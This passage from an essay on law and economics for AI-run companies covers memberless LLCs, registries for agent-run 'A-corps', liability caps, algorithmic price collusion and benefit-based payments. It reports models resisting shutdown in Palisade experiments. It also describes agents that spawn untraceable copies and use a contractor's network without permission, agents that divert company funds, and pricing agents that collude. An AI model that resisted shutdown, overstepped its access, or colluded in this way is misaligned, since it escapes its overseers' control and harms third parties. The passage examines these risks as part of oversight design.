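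Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejected the objection that courts would find some way to stop this, whatever the statutes say. He had also described a version in which two LLCs become members of each other before their founder leaves both, so neither is left without a member. Even a rule that every company must have a human member might achieve little. Bayern asked how an LLC without members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree.

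In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki took the legal argument seriously and argued that companies without human controllers would greatly increase the threat from AI. LoPucki expected such companies to be useful mainly for crime and wanted to ban them. Bayern later quoted LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

If a state banned these companies, a criminal could still run the same software without registering anything, and its victims would have no company to sue. Bayern thought a state could instead register such companies on condition that they pay an annual fee, keep a digital address for legal papers, and pay any judgment against them. He also pointed out that a designer remains liable for negligently releasing a dangerous program, with or without an LLC.

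LoPucki's argument is stronger when a company does register but has no owner. Nobody would receive the profits, notice that the company had stopped making anything useful, or have the right to close it. Only customers, suppliers and courts could restrain it.

According to the forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had passed laws by June 2025 for decentralised autonomous organisations like those in Critch's story, though people who hold digital tokens can still vote in them. By contrast, Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

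### Finding the AI responsible

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user asks an AI assistant to fix a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems report that they followed their instructions, and nobody can trace the copy that approved the connection.

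A victim in such a case has to find the person behind the agents, which the article calls the problem of thin identity. But that person may have taken reasonable care, and Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The article therefore proposes penalties that also affect the agents, by taking away resources they need for their goals. This raises the problem of thick identity, which is working out which programs share the goals that led to the harm.

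The article uses twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. If Anna is punished for whatever Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is content when either succeeds, punishing only one leaves the other free to continue for both. Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Several models resisted more when told that no other copy existed.

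The article proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or **A-corp**, which people own and AI agents run. A public registry would record its human owners. The A-corp itself would own the money and computing power its agents use, and could make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner would give a managing agent a secret digital key for signing the company's contracts and issuing narrower permissions to other agents. The managing agent could let one agent read network settings, for example, and another spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against the registry before dealing with the agent. If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the signatures back to the company and its owners, even if the agents involved had been deleted.

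The manager would have good reason to choose its collaborators carefully. If it gave full control to an agent with different goals, the newcomer could spend all the money, and the manager could not go to court, because the law would recognise only the company. If the newcomer broke the law in the company's name, the company would be penalised. In one of the article's examples, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul meets a copy trying to book one to Copenhagen. The first agent can let the copy compare taxi fares, then give it more authority if it proves reliable.

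Some managers would still choose badly, and their companies would run out of money and computing power. The surviving A-corps would therefore tend to be those whose agents worked towards consistent goals. This is Alchian's market selection again, and it favours such companies whether or not their goals are good for people, so a well-organised fraud would survive until someone caught it.

The article also accepts that the agents' goals may differ from their owner's. If the company does well, she may let the agents use some of its resources for their own purposes, as a kind of salary. Without her permission, this would be diversion in Pinter's sense. In an A-corp she could set a limit and include the cost in her accounts, though she would still have to detect anything they took beyond it.

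Signatures work best for deals, because the other party, such as a bank, can refuse an unsigned request. An agent breaking into a computer has no reason to identify itself, and a pedestrian cannot check the credentials of the vehicle that hits her. The article therefore proposes eventually requiring AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and punishing businesses that deal with agents without checking that they are registered. A company could still secretly use unregistered agents for illegal work, so investigators would need other evidence, such as records of who paid for the computing power.

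### When the damages exceed the assets

Once a victim can find the company, liability can change which producer wins. In the earlier bakery example, if the smoky bakery has to pay the neighbours 3 per loaf for the smoke, its cost per loaf rises from 2 to 5, and the clean bakery wins with a cost of 3. This works even if the agents running both bakeries care only about profit.

The neighbours may not always win their case. If they recover damages for only one smoky loaf in five, the average payment is 0.60 a loaf, and the smoky loaf costs 2.60, still less than the clean one. The clean loaf would be cheaper only if the court awarded more than 5 for each smoky loaf in the cases the neighbours win.

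The bakery may also be unable to pay. Suppose it sells a million loaves before the neighbours prove that its smoke made them ill. It owes them 3 million but has only 400,000, so it pays 0.40 a loaf and closes. Its total cost, including damages, was 2.40 a loaf, and by then the clean bakery may have closed too. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that barely covers its costs builds up little for a court to seize.

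*How to Count AIs* proposes that owners normally lose no more than they invested, as with ordinary companies, partly to encourage people to register their agents. Courts could make owners pay more if they had given the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. A person who ordered the harm or negligently created the agent that did it would also be liable. But if the owners had acted properly and the company had no money left, the victims would not receive full compensation.

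The limit on what a court can take also affects the agents' choices before any harm is done. Suppose a company with 100 in assets can earn another 30 through a plan that has a one in ten chance of doing 1,000 of damage. The average damage is 100, but a court can take at most the company's 130, so the plan costs the company only 13 on average and the company goes ahead. The risk of losing everything would outweigh the gain only if the company started with more than 270 in assets.

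Governments could require companies to hold more capital or buy insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full 1,000 would charge at least 100 for this plan, far more than the plan earns, and would want to inspect the agents before selling a policy. Capital requirements also make it harder to split a dangerous business among many companies with few assets. But they make it more expensive for small, honest rivals to enter the market, and no insurer could pay for a disaster that ruined most of its customers at once.

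### Prices without an agreement

A cartel also makes customers worse off, but the law often has trouble identifying the offence. The main American law against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The vending machine agents that proposed a minimum price and accepted it in writing would have left a prosecutor plenty of evidence, but the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues tested left none because they only watched each other's prices.

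Human shopkeepers can lawfully do the same. Courts that banned prices merely for being high would have to work out the competitive price of every product. If they banned sellers from responding to one another's prices, a seller could no longer match a rival's discount. The problem is a particular pattern of response, in which each seller expects the other to punish a price cut. This pattern may arise without either owner asking for it.

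As evidence that this matters outside the laboratory, Hadfield and Koh cite German petrol stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. They also warn of "backdoor" collusion, in which a developer sells companies agents that are good at keeping prices high together. The companies would not need to speak to each other, and the developer could charge more for the agents.

Sharing a supplier does not by itself prove a conspiracy. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same company's pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits forcing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. The law might cover a shared adviser like the one in Tian's experiment,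 but it is much less suited to two separate agents that have each learned to hold back from competing.

The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing programs instead of looking for an agreement between companies. A regulator could give a program a series of invented prices and see whether it punished a rival for undercutting it. With language models, the regulator would also have to test the instructions, since Fish and colleagues found that a few harmless-looking phrases in them could raise prices. The regulator would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model or the instructions.

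Other reforms would make restraint harder to learn or less profitable. Hadfield and Koh describe research by Abada and Lambin which suggests that some algorithms collude because they try too few alternatives, and that forcing them to experiment brings prices closer to the competitive level. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied online marketplaces that show sellers to more customers when they cut their prices. In the earlier example with two sellers, undercutting the monopoly price gained a seller 7 for one round and cost her 12 in a one-round price war. If the marketplace also sent her 20 of her rival's remaining customers, she would gain about 20 by undercutting, which is more than the price war would cost her.

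But a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may prefer high prices, so a regulator might have to require this design. Admitting more sellers is a simpler remedy where possible.

### Paying companies for the good they do

Liability and competition law punish harmful conduct, while *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes changing what companies earn money for. An AI-enabled intermediary would negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they benefited those consumers, judged by the consumers' own values. A fitness company, for instance, would earn more when its members stayed healthy and energetic, instead of collecting the same fee even from those who never came.

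Such an intermediary could help with two of the market failures described at the start. It could judge quality for buyers who cannot, and it could bring thousands of buyers together to bargain better with a powerful seller. An AI-run company that was paid for improving its customers' health would not need to care about their health to pursue it.

The outcome then depends on who measures the benefit. If the supplier does, it can report whatever result earns it the most. If the intermediary does, consumers have to trust its judgement and need a way to replace it. An intermediary competing for members may attract more by reporting flattering results, much as the sellers in El and Zou's experiment did better with a more persuasive style.

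Suppose a fitness company receives 40 for every member whose health score improves. Improving a member's health costs it 30 and manipulating the score costs 5, so it earns 10 by helping and 35 by cheating. If audits catch one false score in four, the company must lose more than 100 each time it is caught, including the returned fee, for helping to be more profitable. For benefits such as friendship or meaningful work, it may be unclear when a score is false.

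*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes asking people about the values behind their choices, to make measurement harder to distort. In the method it describes, a language model interviews participants about a difficult decision until they identify what they think deserves attention. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given situation. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. The trial concerned how ChatGPT should answer sensitive questions. It shows that people may accept such a process, but not that the process can withstand companies whose income depends on the answers.

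The intermediary pays only for benefits to its own members, and people who live near a factory may not buy its products. A factory that fills its neighborhood with smoke could therefore still earn an excellent score. People with no money would also need someone else to pay for their membership.

The paper's other proposal is a higher tax on businesses that are detached from human well-being or work against it. The revenue could pay for services for people with little money. But it is hard to tell which businesses are detached. A flour mill may sell only to bakeries, just as the steel company in Alexander's closed loop sells only to a robot maker. A tax on every company without human customers would make bread more expensive. An official would have to follow the flour through the supply chain and decide how much the final product was worth to the people who received it.

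A tax on measurable harm, such as smoke, requires much less judgement. Benefit payments might work best at first for services whose results someone independent can check, such as repairs or language lessons.

### If the company moves abroad

All these rules cost companies money, which gives them a reason to move. LoPucki feared that companies run by algorithms would settle wherever regulation was weakest. Bayern's argument about the single permissive state supports this concern, and he thought only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies from existing. An AI-run company could move its registration within minutes and would have no staff who might refuse to relocate.

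*How to Count AIs* answers LoPucki by pointing out that a company has to do business somewhere as well as register somewhere. A large country could require every company, wherever it was founded, to be registered and have adequate assets before it sells to people or buys computing power there. Suppose complying costs a foreign company 25 a year, and its customers in that country bring it 40 a year in profit before that cost. The company earns 15 by complying and nothing by staying out, so it complies.

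This threat weakens if human demand shrinks. If the same customers lose their wages and bring in only 20, the company gives up the market and sells to other AI-run companies instead. A government that waits to act until people have little to spend will have lost much of its influence over companies that sell to them.

Banks are a second point of control. They can refuse payments to companies with no identifiable owner, and checking a digital registry would take a fraction of a second. A company could switch to cryptocurrency, as Bayern imagined, but only if its suppliers accepted it. Some would, particularly if they also wanted to avoid attention. The article therefore proposes making businesses share liability for harm done by unregistered agents they deal with.

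Governments have some leverage over any company that needs land, power and computing, even one with no human customers. A factory needs a site, and a data centre needs a large and steady supply of electricity, so the government of the country where they stand can disconnect or seize them. Lenient countries may offer land and power, but the company would still need advanced chips, which only a few companies make. Countries that control the chip supply could make sales conditional on common rules. This would work only if enough of them agreed, and each would be tempted to offer easier terms to attract investment, as governments do in one version of Critch's story.

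Speed creates a separate problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a hypothetical AI system that obtains permits for a large construction project before the people the project would displace can organise. It suggests that AI representatives, trained on what those people value, could negotiate for them in real time. The paper leaves open how such representatives could stay democratically legitimate when they act too fast for people to oversee them.

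For physical projects, a simpler method is for the government to withhold permits until the public has had several months to object. The company may have finished its plans in an hour, but it still needs permission to build and a connection to the power grid. The waiting period would delay good projects along with bad ones. It would fail if officials approved whatever their own AI advisers recommended, or if the government no longer had much reason to listen to voters. It would also do little about software that rents computers already running in another country. Whoever supplies the computing power has the best chance of stopping that software.
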